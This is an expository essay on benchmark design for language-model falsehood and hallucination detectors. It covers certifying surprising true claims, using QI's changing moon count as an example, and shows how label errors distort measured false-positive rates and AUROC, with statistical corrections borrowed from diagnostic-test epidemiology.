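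Kyle Stanford, in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), explains how a whole scientific community could go wrong. Scientists often accept a theory because it beats every rival they can think of, but the true theory may be one that nobody has thought of yet. Charles Darwin supposed that children resemble their parents because every part of the body sends particles to the reproductive organs. Stanford argues that Darwin never seriously considered the alternative that parent and child both develop from the same inherited material. Agreement among Darwin's colleagues would not have helped, because they hadn't considered this alternative either.

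A larger and more varied scientific community should miss fewer alternative explanations. But Stanford has argued that peer review and competition for grants make modern scientists more cautious about unorthodox ideas than the gentleman amateurs of the nineteenth century were, so a bigger community may explore fewer alternatives than we would expect from its size. Some claims, such as that continents move, no longer depend on ruling out alternatives, because satellites now measure the movement directly.

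Together, these arguments support certifying observations and well-measured regularities over deep explanations. Passing Vickers's test is still sufficient for most items that aren't about fundamental theory. Requiring it would be far too strict, since nobody has surveyed scientists about anchoring or most other individual effects.

Measuring expert agreement is feasible but laborious. In 2023 Vickers and colleagues asked 20,085 scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries whether science had put it beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes COVID-19, and 6,807 responded. If a dataset builder asks only 100 randomly chosen experts and 95 agree, the 95 percent confidence interval for the whole community runs from about 89 to 98 percent, so the builder can't tell 95 percent agreement from 90. If 294 of 300 agree, the interval runs from about 96 to 99 percent. The survey should use the exact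 wording of the dataset item, because experts may agree that an effect exists and disagree about nearly everything else.

### How many moons does Earth have?

The quiz show *QI* changed its answer to this question for different reasons. In 2003 it counted two moons of Earth, the Moon and an asteroid called Cruithne, and a contestant who said "one" lost points, according to British Comedy Guide's *Series A, Episode 2*. By 2004 astronomers had found three more asteroids that share Earth's path around the Sun. The show reasoned that if Cruithne was a moon, so were they, and the answer became one or five, according to British Comedy Guide's *Series B, Episode 6*. In 2013 it became about 18,000.

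The show's count rose from two moons to five because astronomers found more objects that fitted its definition, which had not changed. Whether the right count is one or five depends on the definition. *The population of natural Earth satellites* (Granvik, Vaubaillon and Jedicke, 2011) separates satellites from quasi-satellites by what holds them in place. A quasi-satellite orbits the Sun and only stays near Earth, so its path would barely change if Earth and the Moon vanished. By that standard, none of the show's four extra objects was a moon.

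No authority seems to have made this distinction official. Live Science reports that there is no scientific definition of a moon, and that the planetary scientist Francis Nimmo couldn't find one from the International Astronomical Union, which approves the names of celestial objects. British Comedy Guide adds a correction that Earth has officially had one moon since 2006, but gives no source. It may have confused this with the definition of "planet" that the Union adopted that year, which excluded Pluto.

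That decision changed the status of another of the show's answers. In 2003 *QI* said there were eight planets and penalised contestants for saying nine, the number most astronomers and textbooks then gave. Three years later eight became the official number, although nothing about Pluto had changed.

The figure of 18,000 probably comes from misreading a simulation result. Granvik and colleagues simulated 10 million asteroids passing Earth, and 18,096 of them went round it at least once before escaping. The University of Hawaiʻi at Mānoa's press release *Team of astronomers conclude that Earth usually has more than one moon* (2012) mentions "the 18,000 objects that were captured by Earth's gravity", which is easy to mistake for a count of real objects. The number depends on how many asteroids the researchers simulated, and 20 million would have given about 36,000.

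They estimated that in the real sky, Earth has at least one captured object a metre across at any given time. Jedicke told National Geographic (2012) that there might also be about a thousand larger than a softball. Astronomers have found very few of them. Universe Today lists four asteroids that Earth has held temporarily, including 2006 RH120, which stayed for about a year.

A dataset builder has to know whether the world changed or only our knowledge of it did, because that determines whether an old label was ever right. 2006 RH120 arrived and left, so a claim about its position could be true one year and false the next. Astronomers found the quasi-moon 2025 PN7 in August 2025, but The Planetary Society's *Earth's quasi-moons, minimoons, and ghost moons* reports that it has been near Earth for about 60 years. Its discovery matters only if such objects count as moons, in which case the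 answer "five" was already false in 2004, although nobody knew about 2025 PN7 then.

The item could instead read "As of October 2026, the Moon is the only natural object that astronomers know to orbit Earth permanently." This wording uses the disputed word "moon" only as the Moon's name, and because it is dated, a later discovery can't make it false. It may even surprise people who have heard of mini-moons.

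### Dates and reviews

Adding a date keeps a claim from becoming outdated if it describes what people knew or a state of affairs that changes, but it can't fix a claim that was always false. "In 2004, Earth had five moons" is no more true than the undated version, whereas verifying "By 2004, astronomers had found four asteroids that share Earth's orbit" would only require checking the catalogues. The builder should put the date in the item itself, because a detector is given the claim without the dataset's documentation.

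Each item also needs a review date based on what could overturn it. A proof needs no review once its wording is sound. A builder might recheck world records every year and laws whenever a legislature amends them. For psychological effects, the builder might search the replication databases again every year or two. Events such as a retraction, a large new replication or a vote by a body that sets definitions should prompt an immediate check.

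If an item's review date passes without a check, the item should leave the scored set until someone checks it. The builder should keep the old version and record why a label changed, because otherwise nobody could tell which score to correct. A detector that flagged "no millipede has a thousand legs" in 2020 made a mistake by the evidence then available, or perhaps a lucky guess, while one that flags it now is right.

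### What exclusion costs

The simplest policy is to drop every claim that is contested or might soon change. That keeps the label error rate low, but it also changes what the test measures. The counterintuitive claims that remain are mostly old ones, such as the Monty Hall problem or the birthday problem, which appear in many books and web pages. A language model has probably read the correct answers many times, so a detector built on it may accept these claims but flag newer true ones that sound just as strange.

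Suppose a dataset has 600 familiar surprising truths and 400 newer ones, and a detector flags 10 percent of the familiar ones and 35 percent of the newer ones. Suppose also that the builder drops three-quarters of the newer claims because somebody disputes them.

| | True claims | Flagged | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 600 | 60 | 10% |
| Newer | 400 | 140 | 35% |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |
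| After exclusion | 700 | 95 | 13.6% |

Although every remaining label is correct, the measured rate is about a third too low. The numbers are invented. A detector could in principle do better on newer claims, but familiar claims have an obvious advantage.

Medical researchers call the analogous problem spectrum bias. Ransohoff and Feinstein described it in 1978, after tests that looked excellent in early studies disappointed doctors in practice. The early studies compared people who were plainly ill with people who were plainly healthy, but doctors need tests for the patients in between. Lijmer and colleagues (1999) found that the diagnostic odds ratio was about three times as high in studies that recruited patients and healthy controls separately as in studies of ordinary patients. This ratio is the odds of a positive result in sick people divided by the odds in healthy people.

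A builder can keep disputed claims in a separate contested set. Nobody can count false positives in that set, because nobody knows which claims are true, but the share a detector flags is still informative. If a detector flags 15 percent of certified claims and 60 percent of contested ones, it may be responding to signs of dispute, unfamiliarity or actual falsehoods, and a developer would want to find out which. The contested set should not have true or false labels. Seo and colleagues kept the original labels on their ambiguous items in GrayFacts, and the resulting scores were very hard to interpret.

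Another option is to label each claim with the probability that it is true, based on expert forecasts or on how often similar findings have replicated. This keeps information that would be lost by excluding uncertain claims, and it suits detectors that output probabilities. But the labels have to be calibrated, so that about 70 percent of the claims marked 0.7 are true, and checking that may take years of replications.

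Weighting a detector's flags by probability labels also doesn't give its true false-positive rate. Suppose 100 claims each have a 70 percent chance of being true, and 70 of them are. A good detector flags 14 of the true claims and 24 of the 30 false ones, so its false-positive rate is 20 percent. If the builder counts each of the 38 flags as 0.7 of a false positive, the total is 26.6 out of 70, or 38 percent. This estimate is too high because it ignores the detector's ability to distinguish true claims from false ones that have the same label.

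Most builders should probably calculate the false-positive rate from certified claims alone, report it separately for familiar and newer claims, and publish the flag rate for contested claims beside it. They should also record whether each detector flagged each contested claim. When a large replication later settles one of these claims, builders can score the saved results against the new label to see how each detector classified the claim before the answer was widely available. The claims settled first may not be typical, since researchers tend to replicate findings that are famous or cheap to test, but the saved results would give some direct evidence about newer counterintuitive claims that a set of long-established truths can't provide.

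## How far do label errors distort a measured false-positive rate?

Even careful certification lets some false claims through, and a developer who tests a detector on the finished dataset can't tell which ones. The measured false-positive rate is the share of items labelled true that the detector flags.

A share 1 − e of the items labelled true really are true, and the detector flags a share F of them. The remaining share, e, are false, and the detector flags a share T of those. Adding the two kinds of flag gives

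F_measured = (1 − e)F + eT

The first term counts the detector's real mistakes, and the second counts the false claims it correctly flagged, which the test scores as mistakes. T is the detection rate on the mislabelled items, which may differ from the rate on other false statements.

Suppose 1,000 items are labelled true but 50 of them are false, so the label error rate e is 5 percent. A detector with a false-positive rate F of 2 percent flags 19 of the 950 true claims. If its true-positive rate T is 80 percent, it also flags 40 of the 50 false ones. The developer counts 59 flags and reports a false-positive rate of 5.9 percent, almost three times the actual rate.

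### Good detectors lose the most

The table shows the measured rate for several detectors, all of which flag 80 percent of the mislabelled items.

| True rate, F | Measured, e = 1% | Measured, e = 5% | Measured, e = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.8% | 4.0% | 8.0% |
| 2% | 2.8% | 5.9% | 9.8% |
| 5% | 5.8% | 8.8% | 12.5% |
| 20% | 20.6% | 23.0% | 26.0% |

Subtracting F from the formula shows that label errors add e(T − F) to the measured rate. With e at 5 percent, they add 3.9 percentage points for the detector with an F of 2 percent and 3 points for the one with an F of 20 percent. This nearly triples the first detector's rate but raises the second's by only 15 percent, so the same label errors distort the rate proportionally more when F is low. Even a detector that never flags a true claim gets a measured rate of 4 percent, and developers who try to reduce that figure further could end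 up training the detector to accept false claims.

A larger dataset doesn't correct this distortion. With 1,000 items, the usual 95 percent interval around the measured rate of 5.9 percent runs from about 4.4 to 7.4 percent, which excludes the true rate of 2 percent. With 10,000 items and the same label error rate e, the interval is narrower but still centred on the wrong value.

A builder can use the formula to decide how strict certification has to be. If F is 2 percent and T is 80 percent, e must be below about 0.64 percent to keep the measured rate within a quarter of the true one. If F is 20 percent instead, e can be as high as about 8 percent. Borrowed TruthfulQA answers that passed one further good check had an estimated e of about 0.4 percent, which would produce a measured rate of 2.3 percent when the true rate is 2 percent. For single findings from social science journals, the estimated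 e was about 4 percent, which would produce a measured rate of 5.1 percent for the same true rate.

### The worse detector can look better

Label errors can also put two detectors in the wrong order. Suppose e is 10 percent.

| | F | T | Measured false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 2% | 90% | 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 90% = 10.8% |
| Detector B | 5% | 30% | 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 30% = 7.5% |

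Detector A flags fewer true claims than detector B and catches three times as many false ones. But B has the lower measured false-positive rate because it misses most of the false claims that are mislabelled as true.

The order reverses when A's extra detections outnumber B's extra mistakes. This happens when 0.60 × e > 0.03 × (1 − e), or when e is above about 4.8 percent. The estimate for single social science findings was only slightly below that threshold, and the estimate for findings that surprise specialists was about 8 percent.

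If both detectors have the same T, label errors shrink the gap between their measured false-positive rates by a fraction e but can't reverse the order. A reversal is most likely when detectors differ a lot in how many falsehoods they catch but only a little in how many truths they flag. Testing both detectors on false statements too would probably have exposed B's weakness.

### Falsehoods that the detector also accepts

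If the detector accepts the same plausible falsehoods as the people who labelled the items, it flags almost none of the mislabelled items. T is then close to zero, and the measured rate falls to about (1 − e)F. With 5 percent of items mislabelled (e = 0.05), a true rate of 2 percent is measured as 1.9 percent, and a true rate of 20 percent as 19 percent. Label errors can lower the measured rate by at most a fraction e of the true rate, but they can raise it to three or more times the true rate.

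The small downward bias can still distort a comparison. Suppose two detectors both have a true false-positive rate of 5 percent. The first flags 80 percent of the mislabelled items, so its measured rate is 8.8 percent. The second learned from the same faulty sources as the labellers and flags none of those items, so its measured rate is 4.8 percent. The second looks almost twice as good because it shares the labellers' mistakes.

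Both biases also occur in medicine, where a test's specificity is the share of healthy people who test negative, or 1 − F. According to *Assessing Diagnostic Tests*, an imperfect reference standard makes the measured specificity too low, and the gap grows steeply as the disease becomes more common. When more people in the study are sick, more of them are mislabelled as healthy, just as a pool with more false candidates produces a higher e. *Estimates of sensitivity and specificity can be biased* describes screening trials in which the measured specificity is too high because the sick people mislabelled as healthy had tested negative, so they counted as correct negatives.

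The detection rate T on mislabelled items depends on how they got into the dataset. Each one is a falsehood that passed certification. Certification would usually have rejected a crude falsehood, such as a true sentence with one word changed, so the ones that remain tend to be plausible or to have a respectable source. A language model may have been trained on the same source, which would make it less likely to detect these items than ordinary falsehoods.

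A failure screen has the opposite effect, because the mislabelled claims that pass it are mostly ones the models correctly classified as false. A detector built on a similar model would probably flag nearly all of them, and T could approach 100 percent.

Tests of image classifiers provide some evidence that models can learn labellers' mistakes. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) compared 34 classifiers on ImageNet photographs whose labels people had corrected. NASNet, a large model, matched the original wrong labels more often than any other classifier but came 29th on the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller model, went from last to first. Removing the errors hardly changed the ranking on the whole test set, where these photographs made up about 3 percent of the items.

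The contrast may be exaggerated, because a related model, ResNet-50, helped choose both the suspect photographs and the proposed corrections, which probably gave ResNet-18 an advantage. But if larger language models also reproduce labellers' mistakes more closely than smaller ones do, the measured false-positive rate would favour detectors built on them.

### True claims labelled false

The opposite labelling error puts true claims among the items labelled false, where it corrupts the measured detection rate. Let g be the share of items labelled false that are actually true. If the detector treats these like other true claims, then

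T_measured = (1 − g)T + gF

With T at 80 percent, F at 2 percent and g at 5 percent, the measured detection rate is 76.1 percent. The drop looks small next to the near tripling of F only because T is large. If a detector catches 99 percent of false statements, the same errors raise its measured miss rate from 1 percent to 5.9 percent.

One mistake can cause both kinds of error. Dataset builders often create a false statement by negating a claim they believe is true. If the original claim is false, its negation is true, so both get the wrong label.

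*Noise-tolerant fair classification* (2019) calls labels like these "mutually contaminated", because the items under each label are a mixture of true and false ones. In the simplest version of this model, the mislabelled items are typical of their real kind, so T and F are the same for them as for other items. Subtracting one measured rate from the other then gives

T_measured − F_measured = (1 − e − g)(T − F)

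Label errors shrink this difference by the same factor for every detector, so they don't change the ranking. For detectors A and B, the true differences are 88 and 25 percentage points. If e and g are both 10 percent, the measured differences are 70.4 and 20 points. A developer who doubts the labels should compare detectors by this difference as well as by the false-positive rate.

### The effect on AUROC

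Many detectors give each statement a suspicion score and flag statements that score above a threshold chosen by the developer. Researchers often compare such detectors by AUROC, the chance that a random false statement gets a higher suspicion score than a random true one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1.

To see what label errors do to AUROC, take one item labelled false and one labelled true. There are three possibilities:

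- If both labels are right, the detector ranks the pair correctly with probability A, its true AUROC.
- If both labels are wrong, the detector appears to rank the pair correctly with probability 1 − A.
- If only one label is wrong, the two items are really of the same kind, and the apparent result is a coin toss.

Weighting these by how often they occur gives

A_measured = 0.5 + (1 − e − g)(A − 0.5)

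If e and g are both 5 percent, a true AUROC of 0.95 is measured as 0.905, and a true AUROC of 0.70 as 0.68. Better detectors again lose the most, but the ranking of detectors stays the same.

Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) derive an equivalent formula in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* for labels that flip at random with the same probability. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) reach the same result for a balanced test set in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, and confirm it in simulations with 5, 10 and 20 percent of the labels wrong. With 10 percent wrong, a perfect detector has a measured AUROC of 0.90. They also calculate that if the errors fall on the items that affect the ranking most, which is the worst case, AUROC can change by up to 0.20, even for a mediocre detector.

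Because the order is preserved, developers can tune detectors on imperfect data. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) credits Menon and colleagues with first showing that the model with the best AUROC on corrupted labels also has the best AUROC on clean ones. The same holds for the balanced error rate, the average of the false-positive rate and the miss rate.

These results no longer hold if the labelling errors depend on something that also affects the detector's scores. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) proves that such errors make AUROC too high or too low by an amount that differs between detectors. AUROC is too high if the labeller tends to accept false answers that the detector also rates as likely to be true.

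Plausibility is the most obvious factor that could lead both the labeller and the detector to misjudge counterintuitive claims. Suppose a detector flags 20 percent of correctly labelled truths and 80 percent of correctly labelled falsehoods as false. Suppose also that 10 percent of the claims labelled true are false, and 10 percent of those labelled false are true. If the detector flags mislabelled truths and falsehoods at the same rates as correctly labelled ones, it will flag 26 percent of the claims labelled true and 74 percent of those labelled false. But if the labeller accepted false claims because they sounded true and rejected true ones because they sounded false, and the detector makes the same mistakes on those claims, the measured rates are 18 and 82 percent. The label errors then make the detector look better than it is.

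### Experiments with faulty labels

*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) tests how realistic label errors affect detector scores. Its benchmark, TRIVIA+, has 3,224 language-model answers to questions about a supplied text. Human annotators marked about 35 percent of the answers as unfaithful to the text. The benchmark therefore tests faithfulness, not factual correctness, and its builders didn't choose items for being counterintuitive.

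Chen and colleagues made four faulty sets of labels. The first came from a language model acting as a judge. The second simulated poorly trained annotators by using the labels of selected annotators wherever these differed from the final ones. For the third, they replaced some final labels at random with ones from annotators who had disagreed, and for the fourth, they flipped labels at random. They put the error rate at 15 percent in every set, but they also report that the language model's labels were only 74.9 percent accurate, so about a quarter of those were wrong.

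The table shows the effect of errors in the test labels. Each score is an F1, which combines the share of hallucinations caught with the share of flags that are correct. SelfCheckGPT checks whether several answers from a model are consistent, and the last detector is a small model trained on labelled examples.

| Test labels | SelfCheckGPT | Judge | Judge with examples | Judge with optimised prompt | Trained model |
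|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.675 | 0.694 | 0.692 | 0.670 | 0.663 |
| From a language model | 0.763 | – | 0.929 | 0.912 | 0.708 |
| From dissenting annotators | 0.678 | 0.680 | 0.682 | 0.664 | 0.664 |
| Random dissenting labels | 0.644 | 0.651 | 0.636 | 0.622 | 0.612 |
| Random flips | 0.611 | 0.609 | 0.613 | 0.607 | 0.620 |

When Chen and colleagues flipped labels at random, every score fell, as the formulas predict. The plain judge's accuracy was 74.9 percent on clean labels. Flipping 15 percent of the labels should lower it to about 67.4 percent (0.85 × 74.9 + 0.15 × 25.1), and they measured 66.4 percent.

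The judge's reported scores don't include a false-positive rate, but they imply that it flagged about 29 percent of the faithful answers and 82 percent of the unfaithful ones. Unfaithful answers were the minority, so after 15 percent of all labels are flipped, only about 9 percent of the answers labeled faithful are actually unfaithful (e). The measured false-positive rate should therefore rise from 29 to about 33.5 percent, a modest change because the judge was already flagging many faithful answers.

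The random flips also moved the trained model from last place to first, although the five scores are so close that chance could explain the change. Chen and colleagues chose the thresholds for this model and SelfCheckGPT to maximise F1 on the test set. If they chose new thresholds for each set of labels, these two detectors had an advantage over the judges.

Labels from the language model instead raised every score. The measured accuracy of the judge with examples was 93 percent on these labels, compared with 74 percent on the clean labels. If the judge's mistakes had been unrelated to the labelling model's, its measured accuracy would have fallen to about 62 percent. Their mistakes were closely related because the labelling model had the same basic instructions as the judge, without the examples. The judge with the optimised prompt also overtook SelfCheckGPT, which had scored slightly higher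 on the clean labels.

Using labels from dissenting annotators lowered accuracy but barely changed the F1 scores. Chen and colleagues suspect that these label errors were mostly on difficult answers, where the detectors were already producing both false positives and false negatives. A developer therefore needs to know which kinds of answers are mislabeled as well as how many.

Other experiments found that errors shared by detectors and labels can change how the detectors rank. Santilli and colleagues tested eight detection methods on ordinary question-answering datasets, using seven ways of labelling the answers automatically. Some of the detection methods are more likely to flag long answers, and some of the labelling methods also tend to mark long answers wrong, whether or not they are correct. Simply counting an answer's length competed well with real detectors when the labels were based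 on word overlap or similarity, but it came last when the labels came from language-model judges, which agreed best with people.

Ielanskyi and colleagues looked for the labels that most favoured each detection method. A method that scores an answer by its least likely word or word fragment ranked in the top three on 12.5 percent of the datasets when they averaged over several judges, but on 50 percent with the most favourable labels. A developer could therefore make a method look much better by choosing the labels, without changing the method. These errors were also in the test labels, and the datasets weren't collections of surprising truths.

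Errors in training labels are a separate problem because they can make the detector itself worse. When Chen and colleagues trained a model on faulty labels and tested it on clean ones, its F1 fell from 0.663 to between 0.631 and 0.643. F1 changed much less for the judges that used only a few labelled examples.

*Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) reports even greater robustness for CES, a detector that compares text with a reference distribution built from labelled examples. The researchers flipped up to half of the labels used to build the reference, and the median AUROC across 80 experiments hardly changed. They conclude that labels from a language-model judge with 80 to 90 percent accuracy are good enough for building the reference. But they left the test labels unchanged, so the result doesn't show that such labels are good enough for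 measuring a detector's performance. If a random 15 percent of the items under each test label were mislabelled, a true AUROC of 0.90 would be measured as 0.78.

No published experiment seems to have varied the label errors in a set of counterintuitive truths. The formula for F_measured still applies to such a set, but the existing experiments don't give a value of T for false claims that experts have mistaken for surprising truths.

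## How can label errors be estimated and corrected for?

Correcting a measured false-positive rate requires an estimate of the label error rate, e. The most direct way to estimate e is to have people recheck a random sample of the labelled items, called an audit sample, using a stricter method than the original certification.

### The audit sample

The sample has to be random, because auditors who check only suspicious items can't tell how many errors remain among the others. Northcutt and colleagues used a program to pick suspect labels in ten public test sets and had crowd workers check them. Of the suspect labels, 51 percent were wrong, which put the average error rate at 3.3 percent at least, since nobody checked the labels that the program had passed. They confirmed errors in 5.8 percent of ImageNet's validation images, while the complete relabelling that Guo used gives 11.1 percent.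 Different definitions of a wrong label may explain part of this gap.

Suppose auditors recheck 300 random items and find no errors. If the error rate e were 1 percent, this would happen just under 5 percent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049), so at 95 percent confidence the audit rules out rates of 1 percent or more, but not rates slightly below that. In general, finding no errors in n items gives an upper limit of about 3/n, so lowering the limit to 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 items. The limit is slightly lower if the audited items make up a large part of the dataset. For example, if the 300 items came from a dataset of 1,000, the limit would be 8 false items, or 0.8 percent.

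If e is 1 percent, 10 of every 1,000 items are false. If a detector flags 20 of them, at least 10 flags must be false positives, so the developer can claim a true false-positive rate between about 1 and 2 percent. If it flags only 10, every flag could be correct, so the developer can claim that the rate is no higher than about 1 percent but can't show that the detector makes any false positives. These limits ignore chance variation in the number of flags.

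When an audit finds no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is higher for a part of the dataset than for the whole. If only 60 of the 300 audited items are newer claims, the limit for newer claims is about 5 percent.

Auditors also miss errors. For ImageNet-Hard, another set of photographs that a classifier got wrong, one annotator's labels put the error rate among the images from outside ImageNet at 41 percent. Guo raised this to 57 percent after correcting for errors the annotator missed, which would mean the annotator caught about 72 percent of them. If auditors catch errors at that rate, e could still be as high as 1.4 percent after an audit of 300 items finds none. Models did worse as auditors. On ImageNet-A, two models found errors in 4 percent of the images, while the annotator found errors in 10 percent.

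Auditors will sometimes be unable to decide whether a claim is true. If they find no errors in 300 items but leave 6 undecided, the builder should calculate the error rate twice, first counting all 6 as true and then counting all 6 as false. This gives a range of 0 to 2 percent, before allowing for sampling error.

### Solving for F

Rearranging the formula for the measured rate gives

F = (F_measured − eT) / (1 − e)

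If the measured rate is 5.9 percent, e is 5 percent and T is 80 percent, then F is (5.9 − 4.0)/0.95, or 2 percent. But the developer usually doesn't know T for the mislabelled claims. If the detector flags all of them, F is about 0.9 percent, and if it flags none, F is about 6.2 percent.

| Measured rate | F if e = 1% | F if e = 5% | F if e = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0–1.0% | 0–1.1% | 0–1.1% |
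| 2% | 1.0–2.0% | 0–2.1% | 0–2.2% |
| 5.9% | 4.9–6.0% | 0.9–6.2% | 0–6.6% |
| 20% | 19.2–20.2% | 15.8–21.1% | 11.1–22.2% |

*Range of F when T could be anything from 0 to 100 percent.*

The lower limit is zero whenever e is at least the measured rate. For example, if 60 of 1,000 items are mislabelled and the detector flags 59, all 59 flags could be correct detections. The totals can't show whether the detector has any false positives, so someone has to examine the flagged items.

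An audit that finds errors also gives an estimate of T. Suppose 15 of 300 audited items are false and the detector flagged 12 of them. T is then probably between 52 and 96 percent. If e is exactly 5 percent, this narrows the range for F to between 1.2 and 3.5 percent. But 15 errors in 300 items are compatible with an e between about 3 and 8 percent. Combining the extremes of both intervals gives a range for F from 0 to about 4.5 percent. This range is cautious because both extremes are unlikely to occur together.

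### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Epidemiologists face the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* starts from the fact that the people who test positive are a mixture of sick people the test detected and healthy people it flagged by mistake. If e is the share of people who are sick and T and F are the test's rates, this is the equation for the measured false-positive rate. Epidemiologists take T and F from earlier studies and solve for e:

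e = (F_measured − F) / (T − F)

In the running example, this gives (5.9 − 2)/(80 − 2), or 5 percent. A dataset builder can use the formula by running a model with known T and F on the items labelled true. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply it to language models that grade other models' answers. Both estimate the grading model's error rates from a calibration set, a smaller group of answers that people have also labelled.

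The formula fails if T equals F, because the denominator is then zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction is also unstable when T and F are close. An error of one percentage point in the measured rate shifts the estimate of e by about 1.3 points if T is 80 percent and F is 2 percent, but by 10 points if T is 30 percent and F is 20 percent.

Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020) object in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* that the estimator often gives negative results and treats the test's accuracy as known with certainty. Solving for F can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a developer measures a T of 80 percent on ordinary false statements, but the detector flags only 40 percent of the more plausible ones that passed certification. If the true F is 2 percent and e is 5 percent, the measured rate is 3.9 percent. Using 80 percent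 for T in the formula then gives an F of about −0.1 percent, so a detector that flags one true claim in 50 appears to flag none. A developer who gets a negative result should question e and T rather than just round F up to zero.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* also considers an estimator called PPI++, which doesn't need T or F. Applied to label errors, it starts with the error rate in the audit sample and adjusts it if a model rejects more or fewer claims in the rest of the dataset:

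estimated e = audit error rate + λ × (model's rejection rate elsewhere − its rejection rate in the audit)

The weight λ is chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. Suppose the audit finds 5 percent of items false, and the model rejects 9 percent of the audited items and 8 percent of the others. If λ is 0.5, the estimate is 4.5 percent. If the model's verdicts are unrelated to the truth, λ is near zero and the estimate stays close to the audit result.

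### Rechecking only the flagged items

Most items checked in a random audit turn out to be correct. Rechecking only the items a detector flagged avoids much of that work, but it misses the errors the detector didn't flag. In the running example of 1,000 items labelled true, the detector flags 19 true claims and 40 of the 50 false ones, so 10 false claims would go unchecked.

| Recheck of the 59 flagged items | Flags left | Items left | Measured rate |
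|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59 | 1,000 | 5.9% |
| Perfect | 19 | 960 | 1.98% |
| Wrongly rejects a fifth of the true claims | 15.2 | 956.2 | 1.6% |
| Wrongly keeps a fifth of the false claims | 27 | 968 | 2.8% |
| Coin toss for each item | 29.5 | 970.5 | 3.0% |

A perfect recheck almost recovers the true rate. But if the reviewers agree with the detector on a fifth of its real mistakes, the detector looks better than it is.

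A lower measured rate after rechecking flagged items is not evidence that the labels were wrong, because such a recheck can remove flags but never add any. If every label were correct and a detector flagged 200 of 1,000 true claims, discarding each flagged claim on a coin toss would leave about 100 flags among 900 claims, lowering the measured rate from 20 to 11 percent.

### The debate over discrepant analysis

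Medical researchers have argued about this procedure since the 1990s, when laboratories were introducing tests that detect the DNA of bacteria and viruses. The new tests could find infections that the reference test, growing the organism in a culture, missed. Researchers who compared them with culture therefore counted some correct results as false positives. In discrepant analysis, researchers run a third test on specimens where the first two disagree, and correct the reference results accordingly. Green, Black and Johnson (1998), in *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates*, examined a version that retests only specimens positive on the new test and negative on the reference. This corresponds to rechecking flagged claims that are labelled true.

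Defenders of the procedure said its estimates of specificity (1 − F) were nearly unbiased. Hadgu (1999) disputed this in *Discrepant analysis*, using a published example in which the procedure substantially overestimated both specificity and sensitivity, the medical term for T. Hadgu also objected in principle that a new test should have no part in deciding who is sick. The US Food and Drug Administration later sided with the critics. Its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) calls discrepant analysis "a more complicated wrong solution" to the problem of bias.

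The guidance includes an invented example with 220 patients:

| | Against the imperfect reference | After retesting disagreements | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick patients the new test detects (T) | 90.9% | 97.8% | 86.3% |
| Healthy patients it flags (F) | 2.8% | 0% | 0.6% |

Retesting made the estimate of T worse but brought F closer to its true value. This won't always happen. *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard* (Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson, 1999) shows that either the original or the revised figure can be closer to the truth.

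The FDA's main objection is that nobody retests the patients on whom both tests agree, although both may be wrong. In its example, the tests agreed on 211 patients and were both wrong about 7. For a set of certified claims, this problem barely changes the estimate of F, which falls from 2.00 to 1.98 percent because the 10 false claims that the detector passed stay in the denominator. It affects the estimates of T and e much more, because a recheck of flagged items misses those 10 claims. A builder who relied on that recheck would put e at 4 percent instead of 5 and conclude that the detector had caught every mislabelled claim.

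The objection about the third test applies in full when a language model rechecks the flags of a detector built on a similar model, because the model would be expected to agree with the detector. *Agreement between gastrointestinal panel testing and standard microbiology methods for detecting pathogens* looked at studies of a panel that detects stomach infections by PCR, a method of copying DNA. The studies used other PCR tests to settle disagreements between the panel and the standard methods. Those tests would be expected to agree with the panel, and they generally did when the panel was positive and the standard methods were negative.

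Hadgu's objection in principle also applies here, because the detector determines which labels are rechecked. The usual remedy is to recheck some of the unflagged items as well. Hawkins and colleagues show how to combine the results, and the FDA accepts such a design if the third test is a reference standard, the best available way to establish the truth. In Hawkins and colleagues' invented example, strict tests on 800 of 3,000 specimens measured T as precisely as strict tests on about 1,450 specimens would have without the imperfect reference test.

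Of the 1,000 claims, the builder could recheck all 59 flagged ones and a random 300 of the 941 unflagged ones. Suppose the recheck finds 40 false claims among the flagged ones and 3 in the unflagged sample. At that rate, about 9 of the 941 unflagged claims would be false, so the dataset would have about 49 false claims and 951 true ones.

| Quantity | Estimate | Range from sampling the unflagged items |
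|---|---|---|
| e | 49 of 1,000 = 4.9% | 4.3–6.4% |
| T on the mislabelled claims | 40 of 49 = 82% | 63–93% |
| F | 19 of 951 = 2.0% | 1.99–2.03% |

This design gives a very precise F for these 1,000 claims, though T remains uncertain. For similar claims outside the dataset, the 95 percent interval for F is wider, from about 1.3 to 3.1 percent.

### Comparing detectors

When several detectors take the same test, the builder has to recheck every item that any of them flagged. Suppose two detectors each flag 19 of the 950 true claims and 40 of the 50 false ones, but only 32 of the false claims are flagged by both. If reviewers recheck only the first detector's flags and remove the 40 false claims they find, 960 items remain. The first detector flagged 19 of these, or 1.98 percent. The second flagged 27, or 2.8 percent, because 8 of its correct detections still count as mistakes.

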